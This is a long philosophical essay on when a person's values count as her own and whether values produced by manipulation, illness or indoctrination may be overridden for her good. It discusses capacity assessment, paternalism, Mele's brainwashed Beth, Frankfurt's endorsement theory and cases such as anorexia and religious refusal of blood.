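# Manipulated values: how authenticity is judged, and when values may be overridden for a person's own good

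## What does it mean to override someone's values for their own good?

To override someone's values for her own good is to stop her from living by what she cares about, in the belief that she will be better off. Most people think this is wrong when the person is a competent adult. Many philosophers and clinicians make an exception when the values are not really hers because a captor, a group, an illness or a machine put them there.

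A woman has spent four months as a hostage. When the police reach her, she refuses to leave her captor and tells them that his cause is just.

In a vignette in *The Thin End of the Wedge*, the philosopher Tarasenko-Struc describes E, a 34-year-old woman with anorexia nervosa who refuses to eat enough to stay alive. E has given up tennis, travel and most of her friends to be thin. Her doctor warns her that she will die within a year without psychotherapy. E says she will take the risk, because she cannot imagine her life without the illness.

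A man installs a video app to learn to cook. The app ranks clips by what it predicts he will watch. A year later he has lost interest in cooking and cares a great deal about a political quarrel he had never heard of before.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. A value, here, is a lasting commitment about what matters, which guides many choices, while a preference only ranks particular options, such as one film over another. In *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), John Christman divides the conditions philosophers have placed on autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions concern how well a person can think and control herself. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are her own. The hostage, E and the man with the app may all be thinking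 clearly, so most of the doubt about their autonomy must concern authenticity.

Christman also distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches, from basic autonomy, which any acceptable definition must grant to most adults. Basic autonomy protects people from interference for their own good, so a definition that excluded half the population would leave that half unprotected. A test of authenticity therefore can't require people to have chosen everything that shaped their values, since nobody chose her own upbringing.

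Interfering with someone for their own good is called paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin analyses it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, only because one believes that doing so will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets can fit this description, and so can a doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress.

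Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice only when the choice is involuntary or uninformed, or while finding out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody present can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist will hold him back until it is clear whether he knows of the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

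Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Suppose a man climbs out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. A "weak" paternalist, who corrects only mistakes about facts, may pull him back. If he wants to jump because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist may pull him back.

Overriding what someone values therefore looks both hard and strong, the kind of paternalism that liberals resist most. But if the man's love of spontaneity is not his own, then his jump is arguably not voluntary, and stopping him is soft paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as covering actions that a person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. Much of the appeal of calling a value inauthentic is that overriding it may then count as soft paternalism rather than hard.

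### Decision-making capacity

Hospitals test patients for decision-making capacity, the ability to make a given medical decision, rather than for autonomy directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, Louis Charland and Jennifer Hawkins stress that this concept developed largely apart from philosophical theories of autonomy, which were too abstract to guide clinicians and tended to count too many decisions as non-autonomous. They consider it an open question whether a competent decision is also an autonomous one.

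The dominant model comes from Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum and has four parts. A patient has capacity for a decision if she can

- express a choice;
- understand the relevant facts;
- appreciate those facts, which means at least believing that they apply to her;
- reason from them, for instance by weighing the risks and benefits of each option.

Tarasenko-Struc's second case, K, shows how appreciation can fail on its own. K is twenty, weighs 85 pounds and barely eats. She understands what her doctors tell her about anorexia but refuses to believe she has it. She insists that her digestive system is damaged and that food or a feeding tube would make it worse. By the standard criteria, she lacks the capacity to refuse the tube. E has no such delusion, accepts her diagnosis and prognosis, and meets the criteria.

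Assessors judge a patient's capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient may have capacity for a blood test and lack it for an operation. They must answer yes or no, because someone must have the final authority to decide. A psychiatric diagnosis is not enough to show that a patient lacks capacity. Some theorists would set a higher standard for refusing a safe, life-saving treatment than for accepting it, because a mistaken refusal does far more harm. Critics find it odd that a person's abilities should vary with the stakes.

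The difficulty here comes from value neutrality, the rule that assessors may examine how a patient reached her decision but may not find her incapable because they dislike what she decided. Doctors once routinely found patients incapable for refusing treatment the doctors thought was good for them. A few theorists still want assessors to consider outcomes. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, though it helped her once before and she may die without it. Her reasoning is consistent with what she now cares about most, but they would still call her incompetent, based on how most reasonable people would judge. The common objection is that this standard lets the majority's values decide for everyone whose values are unusual.

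### Why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood

Religious refusal of blood is the standard example of value neutrality, and any exception for inauthentic values must be consistent with it. Doctors may not transfuse an adult Jehovah's Witness with capacity against his will, even if he will die as a result. He understands that he needs blood and believes that he will die without it. He also reasons well, because refusing serves his highest aim, which is to obey God's commands as his religion interprets them. Other people may find that aim puzzling, but this is not evidence that he lacks the capacity to decide.

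Courts have taken the same position. *The End of an Absolute* (Bioethics Today, 2026) recounts *In re Brooks' Estate* (1965), in which a court had appointed a conservator to consent to a blood transfusion for Bernice Brooks, a Jehovah's Witness who had made her refusal clear. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated the rights of a Witness whom doctors transfused during emergency surgery. It held that competent adults are free to decide about treatment, including transfusions, but that a refusal of life-saving treatment must be clear, specific and unambiguous, and reflect the patient's current position. This freedom does not extend to children, and American courts have repeatedly let the state order transfusions for a child over the parents' objection.

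On 18 September 2026 the Governing Body of Jehovah's Witnesses left red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets to each member's conscience but kept the refusal of whole blood, according to its *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*. A member who turns down red cells now is following her own reading of her faith, whereas in August 2026 she would have been following a rule. Someone who cares about where values come from might think the later refusal is more truly hers. But the right to refuse never depended on that difference, and Brooks did not have to show that she had worked out the doctrine for herself.

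E has the same four abilities as the Witness, so force-feeding her seems just as wrong as transfusing him. Yet the usual view in medicine is that clinicians may force-feed a dangerously malnourished patient with anorexia if this is necessary to save her life and likely to let her recover. Tarasenko-Struc calls this conflict the moral puzzle of anorexia. The first difference that comes to mind is that the Witness's refusal expresses a religious way of life, while E's comes from an illness. But whether a patient's values are her own is a separate question from whether she has the four abilities.

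### Manipulating a decision and manipulating values

From here on, manipulation means influence that changes what someone wants or believes by going around her judgement instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about the details. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle groups most accounts under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Each idea suits some cases better than others. For example, if manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the target almost always notices them. Noggle also distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the "global" manipulation of the free will literature, where someone reprograms all or most of another person's mind. The hostage and the man with the app fall somewhere between the two.

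What the manipulation changes matters more for the question of authenticity. Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation and falsely tells her that it carries no risk of paralysis. He has manipulated a single decision but left her values intact. She still wants to be able to walk, and the lie has misled her about which option serves that wish. Her consent is invalid because she did not understand what she was agreeing to, and the remedy is to tell her the truth and ask again.

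In another version of the case, the surgeon has spent a year flattering and frightening her until she cares more about his research than about walking. She hears the true risk and consents anyway. She already has the facts, so telling her more will not help. If something is wrong with her consent, it lies in the values behind it, and we can identify it only with an authenticity condition, the claim that a choice is autonomous only if the values behind it are the person's own.

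Medical ethics has mostly done without such a condition. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* (Ahlin Marceta, 2018) sets out Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's account in detail. On their account, the everyday choices of generally competent people are autonomous when they meet three conditions. First, the person acts intentionally, meaning according to some plan and not by accident. Second, she understands what she is doing, though she need only have a reasonable idea of what the act is and how it is likely to affect her. Third, she acts without controlling influences that determine what she does. Such influences come in degrees and may be external, like coercion and manipulation, or internal, like drunkenness, severe addiction or a mental disorder.

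The surgeon's lie clearly violates these conditions. His year of flattery is harder to classify. While he is still flattering her, his influence may count as controlling. If he has since retired and nobody is pressuring her, only the value she holds remains. One could call that value an internal controlling influence, as Beauchamp and Childress are prepared to do with mental disorder, but then somebody has to decide which of her motives are influences on her and which are part of who she is, which reintroduces the authenticity condition under another name.

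Beauchamp had considered openly adding an authenticity condition, but he and Ruth Faden rejected the idea in 1986 for two reasons, according to White (2017), *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*. It shifts attention from the particular action to the kind of person who performs it. It is also too demanding, because people often make good choices that are out of character, and many choices, such as which washing powder or sandwich to buy, have nothing to do with anyone's deeper values. White agrees about trivial choices but thinks high-stakes ones are different. Doctors seldom question a patient's competence until she chooses something they think will hurt her, and they are then tempted to treat the disagreement as proof that she has not understood. She can answer them by showing that the choice fits values she has long held. Used in White's way, authenticity protects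 patients from being overruled more often than it exposes them to it.

Ahlin Marceta would make authenticity a fourth condition, but only for people whose medical condition may lead them to hurt themselves or others. For them, an observer may judge a desire inauthentic to the extent that its causes are alien to the person and it departs from how she usually thinks and behaves. This restriction protects most people from having their desires judged inauthentic, but it also excludes the hostage and the man with the app, since neither is ill.

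### The argument for overriding manipulated values

The case for an exception to the usual rule can be set out in five steps:

1. Manipulation produced the value.
2. So the value is not the person's own.
3. So choices that rest on it lack the protection that a competent adult's choices usually have.
4. Overriding those choices would make her better off.
5. So others may override them.

Each step can fail separately. The first fails if the captor gave his hostage honest reasons and she found them good. It also has to be broadened somewhat to cover anorexia, since an illness doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

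Ahlin Marceta challenges the second step with an example from Oliver Sacks. A quiet, shy woman of ninety suddenly began to joke and flirt with young men because of untreated syphilis. She enjoyed her new self and did not want to lose it. The cause of her desires was clearly alien to her, but it still seems wrong to tell her that they were not hers.

The third step assumes that protection depends on authenticity, but the usual tests of capacity do not require values to be authentic. Even a patient who lacks capacity still has some claim to have her wishes count. Charland and Hawkins describe Agnieszka Jaworska's argument that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, though they can no longer reason well about how to get them. Jaworska argues that carers should help them pursue what they value now.

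The fourth is partly a question of fact. Forced treatment may not work on a patient who resists it, and it can destroy the trust her later care depends on. The answer also depends partly on what being better off includes, since some philosophers count making one's own decisions as part of a good life.

Even if the first four steps hold, the fifth needs further justification. A benefit to the person does not justify every means of achieving it, nor does it determine whether a doctor, a relative or the state may act.

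The Witness case can be used to test the whole sequence. Suppose he grew up in the faith and learned as a child to refuse blood, before he could weigh the teaching for himself. If that counts as manipulation in step 1, and no later step blocks the argument, then doctors may transfuse him, and the courts have been wrong for sixty years. A defender of the exception has to find a version that applies to E or the hostage but not to the Witness.

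Most of that work falls to step 2, which needs some way of telling a person's own values from the rest. Philosophers have proposed four kinds of test:

- On an origin test, a value is inauthentic if the wrong kind of cause produced it.
- On an endorsement test, a value is authentic if the person approves of it, or would approve of it knowing how she came by it.
- On a stability test, a value is authentic if it lasts over time and across circumstances.
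- On an identity test, a value is authentic if it fits the person's character, history and other commitments.

The tests can give different results. E approves of her devotion to thinness and has held to it for years, so it does well on endorsement and stability. It might do badly on an identity test, because it has led her to lose nearly everything else she cared about. Her admiration for thin women, above all her mother, is relevant to the devotion's origin, since it began in adolescence, some years before anyone diagnosed her.

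## Does it matter where a value came from?

An origin test judges whether a value is a person's own by how she came to hold it. A value can fail this test even if she holds it sincerely, has thought about it for years and finds that it agrees with everything else she believes.

### Elster's fox and Christman's question

Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has learned nothing new about the grapes. Failing to get them has made him stop wanting them, through a causal process he is unaware of, and he mistakes the result for a judgement about the grapes. Elster thinks this is why the new preference is not autonomous. A Stoic may arrive at the same preference by choice, if she sees that she cannot have something and deliberately trains herself not to want it.

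Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster about the fox but finds his explanation incomplete. Colburn argues that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. If the fox noticed that he despises the grapes only because they hang too high, he could hardly go on despising them for that reason. Because the influence has to stay hidden, it stops him from deciding on the preference for himself.

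John Christman's early test, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), is whether a person would have resisted the way a value developed if she had attended to that process. The value is her own if she approved of the process, or would have, and her approval does not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. To count as rational, she needs only to avoid plainly contradictory beliefs and circular preferences.

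Suppose two women belong to the same religious order. Anna joined because she knew the training would wear down her old attachments. Recruiters kept Clare short of sleep for weeks so that she would stop arguing, and she would have left if she had realised what they were doing. They may now hold the same faith with the same warmth, but only Anna passes Christman's test. He lets the person's own view of the process decide because, for any process that a theorist condemns, he can imagine somebody who would want her choices formed that way.

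One problem with this test is that people often object to how they acquired a value but still keep it. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, imagines that subliminal advertising has given you a desire to donate to charity. You find out and resent the advertisers, but you keep giving because you think charity is good. It would be odd to say that the desire is still not yours. Christman has changed the test to allow for this. The question is now whether a person who reflected on the value in light of its history would feel alienated from it, meaning that she could not accept it as part of her life story.

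Pugh replies that history has become one consideration among several, and is sometimes irrelevant. For example, Alex might detest Ben but be persuaded by Ben's careful, well-researched speech in favour of a policy that Alex has always opposed. Alex might then feel alienated from his new opinion simply because it came from Ben. That feeling reflects his dislike of Ben and is a poor reason to say that the opinion is not his own.

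The other problem is that a thorough indoctrinator will also make the person approve of the indoctrination. Christman saw this early on and therefore requires that nothing distort the person's reflection. But we then have to decide which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it. If Clare now says that the lack of sleep was a gift because it quietened her pride, we can't apply the test until we know whether the treatment produced that thought.

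### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for taking history into account is a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. She formed her values over a lifetime. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has also thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers who erase Beth's competing values overnight and install Ann's.

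Beth wakes up eager to work. The change surprises her, and she concludes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. She examines her new values and finds nothing wrong with them, because she judges them by the standards the brainwashers gave her. In every respect that bears on her work, her mind is now just like Ann's.

Most people who hear the story judge that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy and Beth is not. If that is right, the difference must lie in their histories, because they now think alike, want the same things and feel the same way about wanting them. So a test based only on a person's present state of mind must be missing something. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, accepts this argument and concludes that the historical approach is the right one. The story is meant to prove only that much. Overnight brainwashing has many unusual features, and the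 story does not show which features of a history matter.

Harry Frankfurt denies that Beth is any less free than Ann. On his theory, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, and how she came to want this doesn't matter. Beth wants to be moved by her love of philosophy and has no reservations about it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) reports that Frankfurt has kept to this view even for the most invasive manipulation imaginable.

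Historical theorists reply that the same problem arises for the approval that Frankfurt relies on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza point out that brainwashers can install the approval along with the desire, in which case the match between them is also a product of the brainwashing. Historical theorists also use a later version of the example that is harder to accept. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) retells it. Beth, an exceptionally sweet person, goes to bed one night and wakes up with the values of Chuck, who worked for years to become wholeheartedly cruel. She finds that she wants to kill her neighbour George, reflects on the desire, approves of it and kills him. Frankfurt's theory implies that she does so of her own free will.

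Talbert accepts even this result. A manipulated Beth who hurts someone maliciously knows what she is doing and puts her own desire above her victim's life. Her victim's family would have every reason to resent her, and they could recognize her malice without knowing where it came from.

This is a good argument about blame, but a person can act autonomously without being blameworthy. Pugh, borrowing a distinction from Gary Watson, suggests that an action may be attributable to someone, because it shows what ends she has adopted, even if she is not accountable for it and so does not deserve a penalty. Much of the reluctance to call Beth a free agent may be reluctance to punish her, or anger on her behalf. Nomy Arpaly stresses that the dean has wronged Beth by taking away the character she had made for herself, and one can think this appalling whether or not the love of philosophy is now her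 own. Some readers even feel that another woman has replaced the original Beth, a worry that Mele mentions and sets aside. If they were right, the new values would belong to the new woman as fully as Ann's belong to Ann.

The common judgement about Beth may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems, because it mixes at least three questions, and only one of them is whether her values are her own.

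### Everyone's first values come from outside

Frankfurt's defenders also have a more general argument that starts from childhood. Cyr takes it from a short story by Greg Egan, whose narrator, Mark, can't feel pleasure because of brain damage. A doctor repairs the damage with an artificial network modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men, and at first Mark likes everything they liked. He then uses software to adjust his tastes, but he can only choose the adjustments using preferences he already has. When he falls in love, he wonders whether he is really the one doing it. He eventually decides that his position is much like anyone else's, since his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head.

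In Cyr's version of the argument, each of us began to exist, and none of us had any control over the character we started with. The first time a child acted freely, she must have acted from a character she had not chosen. So either nobody ever becomes free, or a person can act freely from a character she did not choose. If the child can, then the mere fact that Beth did not choose her character cannot be what makes her unfree.

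The argument is a serious problem for Mele's own historical condition. On Pugh's account of it, a person lacks autonomy over a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, cannot now get rid of it, and did not arrange for any of this to happen. She must also have no other attitudes that would support the value, except any that came about in the same way. Beth meets these conditions, but Pugh objects that most adults also meet them for the values they learned as small children. For example, someone brought up to be honest did not consider at age three whether to value honesty, and at forty she could not stop caring about it if she tried.

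Mele could reply that a three-year-old has very little control over her mental life, so perhaps her parents have nothing to bypass. Ordinary upbringing would then not undermine autonomy. But the reply also implies that a sect that recruited students at twenty would undermine their autonomy, while one that took babies from the maternity ward and taught them the same doctrines would not. If anything, most people would expect the second group to be worse off.

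It might help to require something positive of a person's history, such as a real opportunity to question what she was taught, instead of only ruling out certain bad events. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, require that an agent has at some point come to see herself as someone whom others may fairly praise or blame. But many people with ordinary values grew up in villages or families where nobody they knew thought otherwise, and strictly requiring an opportunity to question would imply that their values are not their own. The Jehovah's Witness who learned as a child to refuse blood would be among them. Any acceptable definition of autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, so an origin test must distinguish ordinary upbringing from indoctrination.

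### Where upbringing ends and indoctrination begins

The most natural line to draw is between influences that engage a person's reason and those that bypass it. For Pugh, arguing with someone about what is worth wanting engages her reason, while emotional appeals can do either. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a woman returns money she embezzled after her father tells her that he did not raise her to be a thief. He makes her ashamed, but the shame helps her see a reason she already had to return the money. By contrast, a doctor who tells a reluctant patient that all his other patients do as they are told appeals to her wish to be a good patient, which has nothing to do with whether the treatment is right for her.

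Judging a value by whether someone reasoned their way to it works well for adults but badly for children, because parents teach kindness with praise and scolding long before a child can follow an argument for it. This test also counts values as authentic when they come from an indoctrinator who argues well. For example, a political group could put its recruits through a year of seminars with real debate and accurate statistics, but leave out every fact that counts against the group. The recruits would still have reasoned their way to their new commitments at every step.

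Manipulation can be open, although those seminars suggest that deception is the mark of indoctrination, and Colburn's emphasis on covert influence suggests something similar. Some courts order sex offenders to take drugs that suppress their libido, and Pugh calls this a clear case of psychological manipulation even though the offenders know exactly what the drugs do. Deception can also be harmless in the long run. Suppose a girl decides to become a doctor because her family tells her that her grandmother was a heroic army surgeon. After twenty years in practice, she discovers that the story is untrue. She may be hurt, but nobody would tell her that medicine had never really mattered to her.

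We can learn a good deal about an influencer's character from their purpose, but rather less about what happened to the person they influenced. One might distinguish teachers from indoctrinators by saying that teachers want their pupils to be able to judge for themselves, while indoctrinators want them to hold a belief regardless of the evidence, usually for the indoctrinator's own benefit. But a father who terrifies his son with descriptions of hell may be thinking only of the boy's salvation, and a pupil whose piano teacher cares only about her fees can still come away with a love of music that is entirely his own.

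A better candidate is whether the influence blocks later revision. Mele's condition includes a version of this. It applies only to "unsheddable" values, which Mele roughly defines as those the person can neither get rid of nor weaken much over the period in question. But many of the values people are surest of are unsheddable. A mother cannot decide to stop caring about her children, and it would be strange to count that against her. A clever manipulator also does not need to make a value unsheddable. Weimer observes that the manipulator could leave his victim's powers of self-criticism intact and place the new value at the centre of her identity. She would then judge the rest of her life by that value and rarely question the value itself, so nothing would prompt her to give it up, even though she could.

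Some indoctrination works on the feelings that accompany doubt. Mirja Pérez de Calleja, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the philosophers who stress emotion's role in self-government, has argued that cases of indoctrination show the need for an emotional condition on autonomy. Reasoning well is not enough if a person's emotions prevent her from taking the reasoning seriously. A member of a controlling group may be able to state the objections to its teaching accurately, yet feel such dread and guilt when she considers them that she always stops before reaching a conclusion. She passes an intelligence test and any reasonable test of understanding, but she cannot entertain the thought that she might be wrong and see where it leads.

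This condition identifies something the other proposals miss, and it does not depend on how old she was or whether anybody lied to her. But it applies too widely. A decent person also feels horror when she tries to consider torturing a child for fun, and may be unable to follow the thought to its end. She was deliberately raised to feel that horror. The condition also misses the convert whom a group has won over with affection and flattery, who is not afraid of doubt but is too happy to look into it.

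Each proposal is right about some cases, so they could be combined into a definition on which indoctrination is anything with enough of these features. People may well use the word this way. But the origin test would then be a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which a value stops being someone's own, and much of ordinary childhood would fall somewhere in the middle.

### Would she hold the value without the influence?

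A simpler test is whether the person would hold the value if the influence had never happened, whatever the quality of that influence. If the hostage would never have believed in her captor's cause without being kidnapped, then by this test the belief is his doing rather than hers.

But the same is true of nearly everything people care about. A boy who expected to work in his uncle's garage has a wonderful history teacher at fifteen and becomes an archivist. Without her, he would never have opened an old document. A father whose daughter drowns spends the rest of his life campaigning for swimming lessons in schools. He had never thought about the issue before her death, and he desperately wishes it had not happened. These commitments depend on a single outside event as completely as the hostage's does, yet the father's is probably the most personal thing about him.

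The test also passes some values it should reject. Suppose two sects with the same doctrines recruit outside the same railway station, and one of them recruits a lonely student. If she had missed that sect, the other would have recruited her a few days later. She would therefore hold the same value even without the influence that produced it, so the value passes. One could repair the test by imagining away both sects, but that requires knowing in advance which influences to exclude, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Asking what would have happened otherwise is a reasonable way to find out how much an influence mattered, but it cannot show that the influence was of a bad kind.

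### Manipulators and blind causes

Stories about manipulation usually involve a manipulator, but a person can develop anorexia without one. A test that judges values by their origin can therefore apply to an illness only if it doesn't require a manipulator.

Pugh thinks the origin of a value doesn't matter, at least for autonomy. If autonomy depends on how a desire relates to a person's beliefs and character, then a disease can disrupt that relation just as a hypnotist can. Suppose a small stroke had given Beth exactly the same new values. No one, including the dean, would be to blame, but it is hard to see how her love of philosophy would be any more or less her own.

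Another of Mele's stories tests the same point with an intervention at the start of life. Diana assembles a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary, in a universe where everything that happens follows from earlier events. Knowing the laws of that universe, she has worked out that the egg will grow into a man called Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later after thinking it over rationally. Nobody interferes with him after the egg is assembled. Mele designed the story for the debate about free will, but it also bears on values. An identical egg formed in the usual way would have led to the same life and the same reflections, so if Ernie's values are not his own, it must be because of Diana's plan. Fischer thinks that such plans make no difference. He imagines ordinary parents who conceive a child intending that he will do a particular thing at thirty, and says that their intention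 does not affect the man's responsibility for doing it. Mele answers that Diana, unlike ordinary parents, knows enough to guarantee the result.

Mele's answer points to a real difference between people and causes that have no intentions, though the difference is clearest while the influence continues. A captor, unlike a stroke, can notice that his hostage is beginning to doubt him and change his approach. While he is present, her values depend on his will as well as her own thinking, because he will counter any reflection that goes against him. Once he has left for good, his influence is only another part of her past, and there seems to be no reason to treat its effects differently from those of an illness.

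Treating blind causes as equal to manipulators creates a practical problem, because the effects of blind causes are often hard to trace. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, later behave out of character. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman discuss a hypothetical patient who takes up gambling after the operation and approves of it. They doubt that he is fully responsible, because the stimulation seems to have caused his approval. Pugh replies, citing Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, that there is little evidence that the electrodes cause such changes directly. The patient may instead be adjusting to life without a chronic illness, or the operation may have uncovered existing symptoms. On a historical theory, these explanations could lead to opposite verdicts about the same patient.

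### Can a manipulated value become one's own?

A desire with a bad origin can later become a person's own. The person who learned about the subliminal advertising and still wanted to give to charity had made the desire her own through what Pugh calls post-factum reflection. Mele agrees about cases like this one, because the person's endorsement draws on values that the advertisers did not touch. A desire with a good origin can also stop being a person's own. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. When the danger turns out to be greater than she thought, she decides to stop but cannot. She chose the craving after careful thought, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it.

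Beth's case is harder, because the brainwashers replaced the values she would need for an independent judgement. Mele concludes that her endorsement does not count. Pugh draws the opposite conclusion and defends it with a medical case. Beth later learns that she will be paralysed unless she has brain surgery, which is likely to reduce her intelligence by the equivalent of five IQ points. Before the brainwashing she would have accepted at once, but now she lives for philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks it is clear that she can refuse autonomously, even though she owes the values behind her refusal to the dean. This view also means that Pugh does not have to explain how the rest of us can be autonomous when we did not choose our characters either.

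The example is persuasive partly because Beth has lived with her new values for years. If the surgeon had come on the first morning, when her devotion to philosophy was a few hours old, it would have been much less obvious that he should take her refusal as final. After ten years of teaching, writing and friendships built around her work, it would be cruel to tell her that none of it was hers. Elsewhere Pugh says that the parts of a person's character have authority to speak for her because they last and are fairly stable. So Pugh's own view seems to imply that Beth's values become hers gradually, as she lives by them, which is more plausible than the idea that they were hers when she woke up.

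A harder test is the surgeon who made his patient care more about his research than about walking. Suppose he did this by brainwashing her ten years ago, and she has been devoted to his work ever since. She now asks to take part in his riskiest trial. By Pugh's reasoning her consent is autonomous, so the objection to operating must rest on something else, perhaps a right not to have others tamper with one's mind, a possibility Pugh leaves open. That sounds wrong if he would be the one operating, but less wrong if he has died and another surgeon who never met him has to decide whether to accept her consent.

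## Do endorsement, stability or fit with identity make a value one's own?

Beth's devotion to philosophy has the same cause ten years later as it had on the first morning, so if it has become more her own, the change must be in Beth. Endorsement tests depend on whether she has come to approve of the devotion, stability tests on whether it has lasted through ten years of ordinary life, and identity tests on whether she has built so much around it that it now fits the rest of her.

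### Frankfurt's three addicts

Endorsement tests go back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper. Course notes from Pomona College set out its main definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to move you to act. He gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want that desire to make him take it, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

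Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. Frankfurt thinks that when this addict takes the drug anyway, the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has never cared which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, because he would have the craving whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt says that he takes the drug of his own free will, since the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

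By this test of authenticity, the craving belongs to the willing addict but not to the unwilling one, even if the same chemistry produced both cravings. White mentions two attractions of the test: it doesn't require anyone to have created her own character, and any value can pass it, however odd it looks to other people.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar but less permissive theory in the same decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his 1976 version required that a person identify with her motives, and that other people not have influenced this identification so decisively that we would hesitate to call it her own choice. By 1988 Dworkin no longer required actual identification, only that a person be able to change her preferences after reflecting on them and to act on the result. On that version the willing addict seems to lack autonomy,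 because he couldn't lose his craving if he came to dislike it.

### Why should approval settle it?

Endorsing a value is hard to define. As Christman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "identifying" with a desire can mean admitting that one has it or approving of it. Admitting it is too weak a test of whether the desire is one's own, since an unwilling addict can admit his craving. But requiring approval would exclude traits that are plainly part of a person, such as the ambition of a deeply ambitious man who wishes he were less so.

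Frankfurt later put less weight on what people judge to be best. He describes a mother who concludes that she ought to give up her child and then finds that she cannot. She may be glad to discover this. Frankfurt treats what a person cannot bring herself to do as the surest sign of what she cares about.

A second-order desire is also just one more desire, and it is not obvious why it should represent the whole person. Suppose a boy who grew up in a strict church finds that he is attracted to men, and desperately wants not to be. Frankfurt's original test counts the shame as his own and the attraction as alien to him. Many people would say the opposite, because the church taught him the shame. Finding out whether he approves of being ashamed would not settle the matter, because the same doubt would arise about that approval, and about any approval above it. Gary Watson proposed that a person's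 judgements about what is worth doing represent her own point of view, and David Velleman replied that we can also ask what gives those judgements their authority.

Frankfurt answered by looking for a point at which the person is no longer divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* traces his revisions. In 1987 he required only that no other higher-order desire opposed the endorsement and that the person believed further thought would not change her mind. But an addict who has given up the struggle and drearily accepts that he will always take the drug meets both conditions. In 1994 Frankfurt therefore added that the person must take an active, wholehearted stance towards her own will. A hostage who has stopped resisting because she sees no hope is undivided in a sense, but she is hardly wholehearted. The boy in the church is more troubling, because with enough encouragement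 he could become wholehearted about his shame.

### Would she approve if she knew why she has the desire?

Juth (2005), in *Genetic Information*, treats authenticity as one component of autonomy, alongside competence in making decisions and efficiency in carrying them out. He and Manne Sjöstrand later examined authenticity in psychiatric patients. One way to improve the endorsement test is to require informed approval, so that a desire is a person's own if she would approve of having it, knowing why she has it, even if she has never thought about it. Suppose a man learns that he wants a large car because boys at school laughed at his father's small one. His desire is authentic if he still approves of it after learning this, but not if embarrassment makes him lose it.

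This test is more lenient than Christman's early one, since a person can resent how she came by a desire and still approve of having it. The man whose generosity came from subliminal advertising passes easily. Even Elster's fox might pass. If he found out why he despises the grapes, he might still be glad that he does, since he is better off not pining for fruit he can't reach. Sjöstrand and Juth side with Donald Bruckner against Colburn. Bruckner thinks a preference with a hidden cause can still be authentic.

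Because the approval is hypothetical, whether she would give it depends a good deal on how we imagine her learning the facts. The hostage might hear about her captor's methods from a police officer in one afternoon, or from her sister over several months, and she might reject her new loyalty in one case but keep it in the other. Her answer could also depend on what she should consider. Bruckner would have her consider what the desire is for as well as where it came from, which gives her more chances to reject it.

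### The manipulator who also installs the approval

More information may not help when a manipulator has instilled both a desire and the person's approval of it. If Beth saw a full record of what the brainwashers did, she might be grateful to the dean.

Frankfurt holds to his theory even so. But anyone who wants an exception for manipulated values cannot use an endorsement test without further conditions, since the victims of the most skilful manipulators would all pass it.

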